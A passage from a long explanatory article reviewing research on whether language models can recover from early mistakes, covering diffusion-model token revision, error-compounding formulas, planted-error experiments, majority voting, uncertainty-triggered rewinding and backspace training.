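so a large $\Delta_j$ marks a token that looked right earlier but fits poorly with the newer text. On code, Saber raised accuracy by an average of 1.9% over the usual methods and increased speed by 251.4%. Speed is the main benefit. Tokens placed in the same pass can't take account of one another, so two blanks might end up as "New" and "Angeles". Being able to remove such clashes makes it safer to fill many blanks at once.

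But a fall in confidence shows that a token clashes with its surroundings, not that it is false. If a model commits to a wrong answer early and then writes reasoning to support it, the answer and the reasoning will fit together well, and the confidence may never fall.

Zhao, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *LOCKR*, found that 14.9% to 60.5% of responses had settled on a wrong value by the halfway point, depending on the model and the set of math problems. They paired wrong answers with right ones that looked similar on 18 visible measures, including confidence and stability. A classifier that used only those measures had an AUC of 0.54 to 0.65, which is low partly because of the matching. One that followed the network's hidden states over time reached 0.77 to 0.84, which shows that the network's activity contains information about errors that its visible confidence does not reveal.

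The *LOCKR* system uses that information to decide which responses to repair. It blanks out tokens around the answer in eight ways, has the model fill in each version, and picks the most promising one. This raised accuracy by 2.2 to 5.4 points and used 1.8 to 2.6 times the usual computation.

Developers can also train a model to revise its own tokens. Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) did this with LLaDA in *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* When the model placed one token at a time, its GSM8K accuracy rose to 81.7%, compared with 77.4% for the best alternative. But revision may not explain the gain. Under the same condition, a much smaller model trained by the same method improved from 43.8% to 55.0% while making almost no edits, so its gain must have come from other effects of the training, such as better choices about which blank to fill next.

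Revision did help the small model in other tests. Its accuracy was 19.0% without revision, 26.5% when it could revise throughout, and 30.6% when it could revise only after 90% of the positions were full. Apparently, the model can identify which parts of a response are wrong only once most of the response is filled in.

A newer design makes revision part of ordinary generation. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that starts with random tokens instead of blanks and can change any token in its current block of 256. In one example, a user asks for the value of $7 \times (\sqrt{111 + 10} - 3) - 9^2$, with the answer first. Gemma 4, the left-to-right model from which Google built DiffusionGemma, answered −1, worked through the arithmetic and then corrected itself to −25. DiffusionGemma also favored −1 at first, but it moved to −15 and then to −25 within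 five generation steps, so the reader saw only the correct answer.

This is a single example that Google chose, and DiffusionGemma is less accurate overall than Gemma 4. It also can't change a finished block, so a false premise it accepts in the first 256 tokens stays in place for the rest of a long response, as it would in a left-to-right model.

### When the reasoning restores the old answer

Blanking out a wrong answer may achieve little if the text that supports it remains. Liao and Li (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the State*, tested this with 150 multiple-choice questions that each require combining several facts. Three diffusion models (Dream, LLaDA and its newer version iLLaDA) began answering without the relevant facts. The researchers inserted the facts into a reserved part of the canvas at step 20 of 32, then at step 24 blanked out either the answer alone or both the answer and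 the reasoning.

| Blanked out at step 24 | Correct answers, given true facts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.3% |
| The answer | 55.6% |
| The answer and the reasoning | 96.7% |

The models still got nearly half the questions wrong with the answer blank and the correct facts in view, because they followed their old reasoning back to the old answer. Removing that reasoning as well let them use the facts, but it also made them easier to mislead. When the inserted facts were false, the models chose the planted wrong answer 90.0% of the time.

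Liao and Li also swapped reasoning between two runs of the same question. When the model was given correct facts but reasoning from a run with false ones, accuracy fell from 70.4% to 54.0%. Only the reasoning differed, so it must have caused the drop. These models can write in any order, but the reasoning already written still constrained their answers, as it does in left-to-right models.

The effect varies by model. On 100 questions with short free-form answers, blanking out the reasoning as well as the answer raised accuracy from 8% to 54% in LLaDA and from 4% to 67% in iLLaDA, but only from 65% to 66% in Dream. Liao and Li don't explain why Dream could already recover when its reasoning was left in place.

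They also tried a smaller repair, ranking the reasoning tokens by how strongly each influenced the answer and blanking out only the top-ranked ones. In a smaller test with Dream and LLaDA, blanking out the top 75% along with the answer brought accuracy to 70%, compared with 99% for blanking out everything. The support for a wrong answer seems to be spread across much of the reasoning, which is a problem for methods that remove only a few suspicious tokens at a time. The same could be true of a false premise that a response repeats in several sentences, but none of these experiments tested one.

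## Can a reasoning model recover from a wrong first step?

A left-to-right model can't delete a mistake, so it can recover only by writing something that overrides it. A well-known argument against these models assumes that they never recover. It uses the error accumulation formula that Bachmann and Nagarajan discuss, in which a text of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$ if the error rate per token is $e$. At an error rate of 1%, about 37% of 100-token texts are correct, and almost no 1,000-token texts are.

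Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the best-known version of the argument that errors compound exponentially to a 2022 paper by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The algebra is correct, but the argument assumes that the error rate is the same at every token, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects them. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still assumes that the model never corrects its errors.

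Arbuzov, Shvets and Bei (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the constant error rate. They argue that the errors that matter fall on a few "key tokens", about 5–10% of a text, and that the rest are nearly always right. With $k$ key tokens, the probability of a correct text becomes

$$(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

If 50 of 1,000 tokens are key, each with a 1% error rate, and the others never go wrong, about 60% of texts are correct. But if key tokens stay at 5% of the text, the probability of a correct text still falls exponentially with length, only 20 times more slowly than if every token had a 1% error rate. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the number of key tokens, $k$, grows more slowly than the text. Much of the evidence they cite concerns which tokens depend on distant context, not where errors occur.

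Sinha and colleagues invert the formula to calculate how many steps a model can take before its chance of making no errors drops to one half. At 99% accuracy per step, it can take 69 steps, and at 99.9% it can take 693, so a small gain in accuracy allows much longer tasks. When they had models add up a list of numbers in a single turn, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If GPT-5 never corrected an error, it would have needed an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps. But the test scored only the final sum, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 made very few errors or fixed some along the way.

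### What repair changes

Miranda proposes testing a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of getting back. Let $r$ be the probability that a text in error returns to a correct path at the next step, and $q_t$ the probability that it is in error after $t$ steps. Then

$$q_{t+1} = (1-r)\,q_t + e\,(1-q_t)$$

The first term covers errors that persist and the second covers new ones. In the long run the two balance, which gives

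$$q = \frac{e}{e+r}$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, even modest repair makes a large difference.

| Chance of repair per step | In error after 100 steps | In error in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 43% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 9% |

The dispute is therefore about the value of $r$. If $r$ is 0.1, a text of 10,000 steps is no more likely to end in error than one of 100 steps.

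This formula gives the chance that a text is in error at a particular step, not the chance that it has been in error at any step so far. It is the right measure for a chain of thought, where only the final answer matters, but not for an ordinary reply, because the reader also sees errors that are later corrected.

A single value of $r$ can also hide errors that the model never repairs. Suppose a model never notices one in ten of its errors and has a 10% chance per step of repairing each of the others. After 1,000 steps, about 60% of its texts would contain an error it will never fix.

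Experiments usually measure the share of whole responses that recover, $R$. If $m$ steps remain, and setting aside any new errors,

$$R = 1-(1-r)^m$$

With 30 steps left, 96% of responses would recover if $r$ were 0.1. For 40% to recover, $r$ would have to be only about 0.017.

### After a wrong first step

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, sampled 64 responses to each of 60 competition math problems and dropped the problems that a model always or never solved. To judge a first step, they cut the reasoning off after it and made the model answer immediately. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs), the full response was correct 79.7% of the time when this early answer was right and 39.7% when it was wrong.

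Hard problems produce more bad starts and more bad endings, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. Among problems of similar difficulty, the gap was still 33 to 43 points. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. (The paper's claim about five families of models rests on weaker evidence, namely that the first step resembles the conclusion more closely than later steps do.)

A wrong early answer doesn't always mean the first step was wrong, though. The step may have been sound but unfinished, a problem that also affected the forced answers in Wang and Zhu's experiments. So some of the 39.7% may not have had a wrong first step to recover from.

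Liao and colleagues also planted errors. They took the model's explanation of a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, and changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. They prefilled this text as the first step, added the word "Alternatively", and let the model continue.

| Model | Correct after a sound first step | Correct after an altered one |
|---|---|---|
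| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 95.4% | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion | 100.0% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 96.0% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 71.4% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 100.0% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 100.0% | 78.7% |

This is good evidence that the first step itself has an effect, because the question stayed the same. Liao and colleagues conclude that people have overestimated self-correction. That fits the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, but the three largest models recovered between 75% and 86% of the time. The word "Alternatively" may have helped them, since it prompts a second approach.

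### Recognizing a bad thought is easier than leaving it

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on four kinds of unhelpful reasoning: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question or a slightly altered one, and reasoning that led to a wrong answer. They first asked the models whether each passage was useful for a given problem. In a separate test, they prefilled the passage as the start of the same models' own reasoning to see whether they could recover.

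The large models were nearly perfect at recognizing unrelated reasoning. But when their own reasoning began with the same text, they mostly kept following it. For example, a model working on a polynomial might start with reasoning about photosynthesis and never return to the polynomial. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92% relative to its original level.

Larger models recovered less often from short, unrelated passages. Given only the first tenth of such a passage, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, and three families of models showed a similar trend, possibly because larger models are better at continuing whatever text they are given. This doesn't contradict the results from Liao and colleagues, because their altered first step was about the right problem.

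The comparison is somewhat unfair because the models were told exactly what to check in the recognition test but had to start checking unprompted in order to recover. They also had trouble recognizing wrong reasoning, so they may have failed to recover from it partly because they couldn't find the error.

Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the planted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when that text was wrong reasoning or a complete passage about an altered question. Even then, the models reached at most about half their normal accuracy. Telling the models in the prompt to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

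### The same error in the user's message

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors in either the model's own response or the user's message. In one example, the model was asked what 1 + 1 is. When its own response began with "The answer is 3", it stopped there, but when the user's message contained the same sentence, it replied that the answer was 2.

Let $A_{\text{own}}$ be the share of correct final answers when the error is in the model's response, and $A_{\text{user}}$ the share when it is in the user's message. Tsui defines the blind spot as

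$$1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning training. At that rate, a model that overcame 80% of the errors in user messages would overcome only about 28% of the same errors in its own text. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some were negative, meaning the model overcame more errors in its own text than in user messages.

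Adding "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With thinking switched off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer after 11.7% of its planted errors. Adding "Wait" raised that to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it reached with thinking switched on. The models could correct the errors once "Wait" was added, so a lack of knowledge can't explain their failures without it.

It is less clear that authorship explains it. An error in the user's message leaves the model with a whole reply to write, while an error at the end of its own response comes at a natural place to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of authorship from that of position. "Wait" might help partly because it keeps the response from ending. Still, the result resembles what Kumaran and colleagues found when they changed the stated source of an answer.

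Planted errors also make the problem look easier to fix than it is. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the models in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors. Models often make an error because they can't do the step correctly, so they can't correct it either.

Planted errors can also differ from natural ones in style. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) altered models' own reasoning at fixed points and found that changes in style, as well as changes in meaning, could impair recovery. Some of the harm from planted text may therefore come from its unfamiliar style.

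### Recovering from a natural error

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, used errors that models had made themselves. Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved math problems in numbered steps and stated their confidence after each one. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first wrong step in each of 2,017 attempts, all on problems that the model being tested sometimes solved.

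At that wrong step, the models' average confidence that they were still on track was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Among steps at the same position in a solution, stated confidence barely distinguished wrong steps from sound ones (AUC 0.50 to 0.56). Only 231 of the 2,017 attempts (11%) still reached the right answer, and in some of those, two errors may have canceled out.

Theron next cut the attempts off just after the wrong step, changed the stated confidence, and let the model continue. In some runs, Theron also prompted the model to re-examine its work whenever its confidence that it was on track fell below 50%. In others, Theron left the confidence unchanged and added a note that the step seemed to contain an error.

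| Model | Unaided | Confidence set to 10% | Set to 10%, with instruction | Told of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% | 27.5% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 13.4% | 20.8% | 32.5% | 35.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 13.3% |
| Phi-4 (14.7 billion) | 3.0% | 24.5% | 38.5% | 43.0% |

(The figures show how often the model went on to reach the right answer. Phi-4's come from only 25 wrong steps.)

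The models recovered more often when their confidence was set to a low number, even though the number didn't identify the error. Setting it to 95% in the same format didn't help, so the models were responding to the expressed doubt and not just to the edit. Theron concludes that these models' main weakness is noticing errors, not repairing them. But repair is a serious weakness too, because even when told which step was wrong, the models failed more than half the time on problems they could sometimes solve.

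Doubt also damages good reasoning. With the instruction in place, Llama finished 76.2% of its correct partial solutions successfully when its confidence was set to 95%, but only 53.4% when it was set to 10%. A monitoring program that inserts doubt therefore has to be right often enough to pay for its false alarms. If doubt raises accuracy by $\Delta_{\text{err}}$ after wrong steps and lowers it by $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ after correct ones, the share of justified warnings must exceed

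$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\Delta_{\text{err}}+\Delta_{\text{clean}}}$$

For Llama this is $22.8/(15.9+22.8)$, or about 59%. For Qwen it is about 28%.

### "Wait" is not a correction

Words such as "wait" and "mistake" are a poor measure of recovery. When Theron combined low confidence with the instruction, 92.3% of Llama's continuations from a wrong step contained such words, but only 32.5% reached the right answer. The words were about as common after correct steps (91.7%), so Llama was responding to the low confidence number whether or not the step was wrong.

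Yang and colleagues read 30 responses in which a 70-billion-parameter model had failed to abandon an unrelated train of thought. In 29 of them, the model stopped to reconsider at least once, but only checked its work on the wrong problem. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), a Mistral model received a partial solution containing an error. It first offered to review the solution and correct any mistakes, but never identified the error.

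Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often reasoning models change their answers. They collected 3,427 responses to math problems from each of eight models and marked every point where the reasoning reached a possible answer, calling the text between two such points a reflection. More than 90% of reflections either repeated the same wrong answer or left a correct answer correct, and usually under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

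The 2% figure can make $r$ seem lower than it is, because it is a share of *all* reflections, including those on answers that were already right. If a model's first answer is right 70% of the time and its final answer 73% of the time, it has repaired at least a tenth of its wrong first answers. Kang and colleagues also start counting at the first complete answer, so they miss any error that a model fixes earlier in its working.

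d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy partway through more than a million pieces of reasoning. These shifts were rare, didn't become more common with training, and seldom improved accuracy. But prompting a shift when the model was highly uncertain did reliably help, so a second look is most useful where the model's own probabilities already indicate doubt.

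Even a real correction may not undo the damage if the model has acted on its mistake. *SecondChance* (2026) tests AI agents, which carry out tasks over many actions, on cleaning up after an error. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of attempts unaided and 27% with a repair plan. In one environment, Llama 3.3-70B corrected 26% of the errors when it had a plan but never completed a recovery. (The benchmark includes errors with no known fix, so a perfect score may be impossible.)

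### Does the network register that it has gone wrong?

A model's internal state might reflect trouble that its confidence score does not. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (*The Value Axis*, 2026) looked for such a signal in Qwen3-8B using 300 artificial conversations in which an assistant has to discover a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs. If the rule is to include a dash, for example, the assistant's prospects improve as soon as it writes one. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state before such moments from the average after them, and called the resulting direction the value axis.

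The axis also worked outside the game, on competition math problems. The model's position along it dropped sharply just before a phrase such as "Wait" or "Actually", and was higher when the model was confident in its answer. Steering towards high value made these backtracking phrases less common, and steering towards low value did the opposite. Steering also changed how often the model judged that a partial solution would turn out to be correct.

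So the network has an internal signal that helps determine whether it continues or reconsiders. But these tests counted phrases and measured stated confidence, not accuracy, and Theron's results show that a model's phrases can be a poor guide to whether its answer is correct.

The signal may also track confidence more closely than correctness. It was usually lower for code with bugs, but it fell more clearly when the researchers replaced variable names with single letters, which makes code harder to read but not wrong. Training the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", raised the value at that word. When the trained models had to use their preferred word in a program, they wrote fewer comments, as they did when steered towards high value.

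Whether the value falls at a model's own first error, before any "Wait" appears, matters for recovery. If it falls there, a program could prompt the model to recheck that step without interrupting sound reasoning. If the model's internal confidence is as high as the confidence scores Theron's models stated, the program will need another way to detect the error.

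## Which ways of choosing tokens keep other openings available?

A model has to detect a mistake before it can correct it in writing. The program that picks the tokens can sometimes avoid relying on the model to do this. Without changing the network's weights, it can start the response in several ways and compare the results, or delete text and have the model generate it again.

Random sampling alone may provide few alternatives, as the small effect of temperature in the original snowballing experiment suggests.

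### Branching at the first token

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, forced the openings to differ:

1. Take the ten most probable first tokens.
2. Continue from each one with greedy decoding, which gives ten complete responses.
3. Return the answer that the model wrote with the most confidence.

Their measure of confidence is the gap between the two most probable tokens, averaged over the set of positions $A$ that make up the final answer:

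$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A}\left(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\right)$$

They asked PaLM-2 Large, a base model from Google, whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year. Greedy decoding gave "odd", with a confidence of 0.117. The fourth most probable first token led to "1964, an even year", with a confidence of 0.949. Once the model had written the year, it only had to identify that number as even or odd.

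The method mostly works by finding openings like this one, which put the reasoning before the answer. In 100 math problems that Wang and Zhou checked by hand, 88% of the most confident responses contained written reasoning. Choosing the response with the highest overall probability solved 37% of those problems, compared with 44% for greedy decoding and 72% for choosing by answer confidence.

| Method, on GSM8K | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
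|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Majority vote over ten samples | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| Ten first tokens, most confident answer | 25.1% | 63.2% |
| One response, with a prompt to reason | 17.5% | 75.1% |
| Majority vote, with a prompt to reason | 39.4% | 85.3% |
| Ten first tokens, with a prompt to reason | 40.2% | 78.6% |

Branching into ten responses takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and asking PaLM-2 to reason took less computation and was more accurate. Current models reason by default, so they probably have less to gain from branching. Branching also helped less on harder tasks. It raised PaLM-2's accuracy from 70% to 94% when the model had to track a coin through two possible flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four.

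The most probable first tokens can also all lead to the same mistake. *GCoT-Decoding* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question asking what category the Austro-Italian War, the Jacobite Rebellion and the Franco-Spanish War belong to. The top three first tokens all led to "diplomatic initiatives", while the eighth led to "historical wars". The system therefore starts its ten attempts from the first tokens ranked 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, up to 89. On GSM8K it beat Wang and Zhou's method with only one of three models, although the two systems also differ in how they compare answers.

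### Supplying the start of the right answer

Branching can fail because no good opening is among the candidates, or because the program picks the wrong one. *On the Tip of the Tongue* helps separate these two problems. The study took factual questions that 16 open models had answered wrongly, prefilled the first token of the correct answer, and let each model continue. It counted only answers of at least two tokens, so the prefilled token never gave away the whole answer. Prefilling that token corrected between 22% and 49% of the errors, depending on the model.

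The cue is also a hint, since someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. To test whether the models were only using the hint, the researchers paired questions that called for the same type of answer, and tried each question with both its own correct first token and its partner's. They compared cases where the model had given the two tokens about equal probability. Four models changed their answers about equally often with either token, but on 60–67% of questions they continued more confidently from the correct one. A hint alone would give about 50%, so the models seem to have some information about the right answer that they fail to use.

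First-token cueing can diagnose such a failure, but it can't repair one in use, because whoever supplies the token must already know the answer. The researchers also tried a search that doesn't require knowing the answer. For each letter and digit, they prefilled Llama 3.1-8B's most probable token beginning with that character, which gave 36 candidate answers per question. They then used the model's own probabilities to choose among the candidates.

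| Method, with Llama 3.1-8B | Correct |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% |
| Majority vote over 16 samples | 51.6% |
| 36 openings, most probable answer | 52.2% |
| Beam search, keeping eight responses | 53.0% |
| 36 openings, with a perfect choice among them | 64.2% |
| First token of the right answer supplied | 64.9% |

The right answer was among the candidates for 64.2% of questions, but choosing by the model's own scores gained only 2 of the 14 points available, because those scores favored its usual opening. When that opening began with the wrong character, the model's confidence in its continuation was higher after the right character than after a typical alternative 83% of the time, but higher than after its own wrong character only 40% of the time. Keeping other openings available is therefore of limited use without outside evidence, such as a search result, to choose between them.

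### Majority voting

Majority voting uses agreement as its evidence. The program samples $N$ responses at a temperature above 0, extracts the answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and returns the most common one:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_i = y]$$

The compute required grows in proportion to $N$, although the samples can run in parallel. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an early result in which voting over 40 samples raised the GSM8K accuracy of PaLM-540B, an older Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

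Whether voting helps depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose, in an invented case, that each independent sample has a 40% chance of being right and that all the wrong samples give the same answer. With three samples, the majority is right with probability

$$3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 + 0.4^3 = 0.352$$

which is worse than a single sample. Now suppose that the remaining 60% is split evenly among six different wrong answers. The right answer is then the most common one, and voting helps. (The program breaks ties at random.)

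| Samples | Right, with one shared wrong answer | Right, with six different wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 35% | 47% |
| 11 | 25% | 79% |
| 101 | 2% | almost 100% |

More samples make the model's most probable answer more likely to win the vote, whether or not it's correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists steady improvement with $N$ as a property of the method, but that holds only for questions where the most probable answer is correct. In the earlier example of the woman who never won the prize, 32% of samples corrected the user. A majority vote among three samples on whether to correct the user would favor correction only 24% of the time.

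*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared voting over 64 samples with taking a single sample on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. These percentages overstate the harm, because they count a drop from 5% to 0% the same as a drop from 45%. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a minority of questions gained a lot.

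Agreement among the samples was a poor predictor of which questions would gain. Even where the samples agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Stopping after eight samples if most of them agreed reduced computation by about a third but didn't improve accuracy.

Qwen was also very confident in the samples that disagreed with the majority. In at least half of them, it gave its chosen option letter hundreds of millions of times the probability of the next most likely one. It had apparently committed to an answer in each response by the time it wrote the letter, so its confidence at that point gave little indication of which response to trust.

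### Do reasoning models make more varied mistakes?

Longer reasoning might be expected to produce more varied errors, because there are more places to go wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found the opposite by running two Qwen3 models with thinking switched on and off. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, the chance that two wrong samples agree is

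$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For example, if three of four wrong samples give the same answer, $C$ is 0.5. On the competition problems in MATH-500, thinking raised the average $C$ from 0.38 to 0.51 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.30 to 0.49 in the 32-billion-parameter model. The average rose in all ten comparisons across five sets of problems. Restricting the comparison to problems the model got wrong in both modes hardly changed the result.

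This does less damage than it could, because the models also made fewer mistakes when they reasoned. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors in both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

Althoubi also tested seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers. None reliably beat a plain vote across 280 combinations of method, model and problem set. Wang and Zhou did have success with answer confidence, but probably because their measure separated responses that reasoned from those that didn't. In their tests, once a prompt had made PaLM-2 reason, choosing the most confident answer did worse than voting.

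In the extreme case, every sample makes the same mistake. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 samples and the greedy response all give the same wrong answer. Voting among those responses can't correct the error, even if the votes are weighted.

Using several models doesn't guarantee varied answers either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Part of the shortfall may be due to weaker models outvoting stronger ones, which can happen even when their mistakes are unrelated.

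### Rewinding when the model becomes uncertain

Branching and voting both require generating several complete responses. A program can use less compute by generating one response and going back only where something seems wrong.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection-Window Decoding*, use the entropy of the next-token probabilities as the signal:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Entropy is 0 when one token is certain, and rises as the probability spreads out. An entropy of 0.5 (using natural logarithms) corresponds to a choice between two tokens with probabilities of about 80% and 20%. If the entropy stays above 0.5 for four tokens in a row, the program deletes those four and replaces them using beam search, keeping four candidates. Llama 3.1-8B rewrote 3.5% to 5.5% of its tokens on MMLU, so the method needs much less computation than using beam search throughout.

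The improvement in accuracy was small. Phi-3-Medium scored 78.15% on MMLU with rewriting and 78.14% with ordinary greedy decoding. When the models used sampling instead, rewriting raised the scores of four models by 0.6 to 2.8 points. But Phi-3, which gained the most, still reached only 74.7%, well below its greedy score, so some of the benefit may come from removing randomness at uncertain points. The results were better on open-ended conversations, where rewriting had a 66.7% win rate against greedy decoding, as judged by GPT-4o.

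Tang and colleagues justify the signal with a theorem. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable response of a given length. They prove, under certain assumptions, that when such a miss becomes apparent, the next token's probability must fall below a bound that is less than 1. Low probability is not sufficient evidence of a miss, because it also occurs when there are several good ways to continue.

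Because the theorem is about probability rather than truth, writing a false answer doesn't count as a deviation if that answer is the most probable response, and the model's uncertainty need not rise. Even when uncertainty does rise, the deviation happened at an earlier token, possibly well before the four that the program deletes.

The prize example shows how the program can miss a false opening. After "She", the model gives "won" a probability of 0.7 and "never" 0.3, so the entropy is about 0.61. That is above the threshold, but the program pauses only if the entropy stays high for four tokens. It doesn't pause here because the other words in "She won it for" are nearly certain.

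Luo and colleagues use a more sensitive trigger. Their program looks for the first dip in which a token's probability falls below 0.2, goes back one token further and tries two alternatives there. When Gemma-7B answered questions about a passage, the program did this on 28% of questions, and they report that it corrected 36.5% of those cases. Those corrections should have raised accuracy by about ten points, but it rose only from 52.7% to 54.6%. The final answer combines several responses, so most of the corrections must either have left it unchanged or been offset by new mistakes. Rewinding at random points lowered accuracy slightly. This trigger would also miss the false opening, because "won" has a probability of 0.7.

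Uncertainty at the start of an answer gives some indication of whether the answer will be wrong. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, the entropy of the first token predicted errors with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.83, depending on the model. A program could pause when this entropy is high, but it would still have to find a better opening, and the model tends to rank the one it has already chosen above the alternatives.

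### Rewinding when a check fails

A check from outside the model doesn't depend on the model's confidence. *ITERGEN* (Ugare, Gumaste and colleagues, 2024) lets a programmer move through a response by grammatical units instead of tokens. It has three commands: "forward" generates up to the end of a chosen unit, "view" retrieves what the model has written, and "backward" deletes it.

One use is turning questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. Models often refer to tables or columns that don't exist, so the program checks each table or column name against the database's structure as soon as it is generated. If the name isn't there, the program deletes it from the text and tries again, up to a set limit. Greedy decoding would produce the same name again, so the program multiplies a token's probability by 0.3 each time it rejects that token.

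Across nine small models and 1,034 questions, average accuracy was 28.9% with ordinary decoding, 35.2% when the program enforced only SQL's grammar, and 41.6% when it also checked names. Models that had trouble writing valid SQL gained the most. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct went from 0% to 50.7%, while Llama-3-8B went only from 46.2% to 47.6% and took about 30% longer per query.

The check also catches only the kind of error it tests for, so a query can use real column names and still answer a different question from the one asked. With IterGen, 89.5% of Llama-3-8B's queries ran without an error, but fewer than half returned the right result.

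To catch a false premise, a program would need a reliable record of the facts in place of the database's structure. It could stop after "She won it for", look up the list of winners and delete the opening if she wasn't on it. Ugare and colleagues didn't test anything like this, and it would be harder than checking a column name. The program would have to recognize that those four words mean she won, and the record would have to be complete enough for a missing name to show that she didn't.

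## Can training teach a model to take back what it has said?

Rewinding methods rely on a separate program to decide when to delete text. Training can teach the model to make that decision itself by giving it a special token that means "delete" and examples of when to use it. The main designs differ in how much they take back, from a single token to a whole response.

### Deleting one token at a time

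*SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) added a backspace action to Llama 2 7B. When the model chooses it, the program removes the previous token from the input, and the model generates later tokens without it.

The method treats writing as imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert. Here the expert is human-written text. Ordinary training doesn't prepare a model for its own mistakes, so SequenceMatch also trains on text that the model generates. It considers how often a writer reaches a partial text $s$ and then takes an action $a$, which is either adding a token or pressing backspace:

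$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\, p(a \mid s) \sum_t \gamma^t P(s_t = s)$$

Here $s_t$ is the text after $t$ actions, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later actions less weight. Training tries to bring the model's frequencies, $\rho_\theta$, close to those of human text, $\rho_{\text{data}}$, by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{m}\left[\left(\frac{\rho_{\text{data}}}{m} - 1\right)^2\right], \qquad m = \frac{\rho_{\text{data}} + \rho_\theta}{2}$$

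The ratio is 1 and the penalty is 0 where the two agree. If the model generates text that people never write, the ratio falls to 0 and the penalty rises to 1. The model can get out of such text by backspacing.

Human text contains no backspaces, so Cundy and Ermon inserted random tokens into it, each followed by a backspace. The model never learns to predict the random token, because the training target at that point is still the correct next token.

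After training on 5,000 arithmetic problems, the SequenceMatch model was more accurate than models trained in the ordinary way, with or without backspace examples. The researchers also gave it four partial solutions with wrong digits added. It deleted the wrong digits every time, but reached the right answer in only two cases. (The paper's caption says three, but one of those answers is wrong.)

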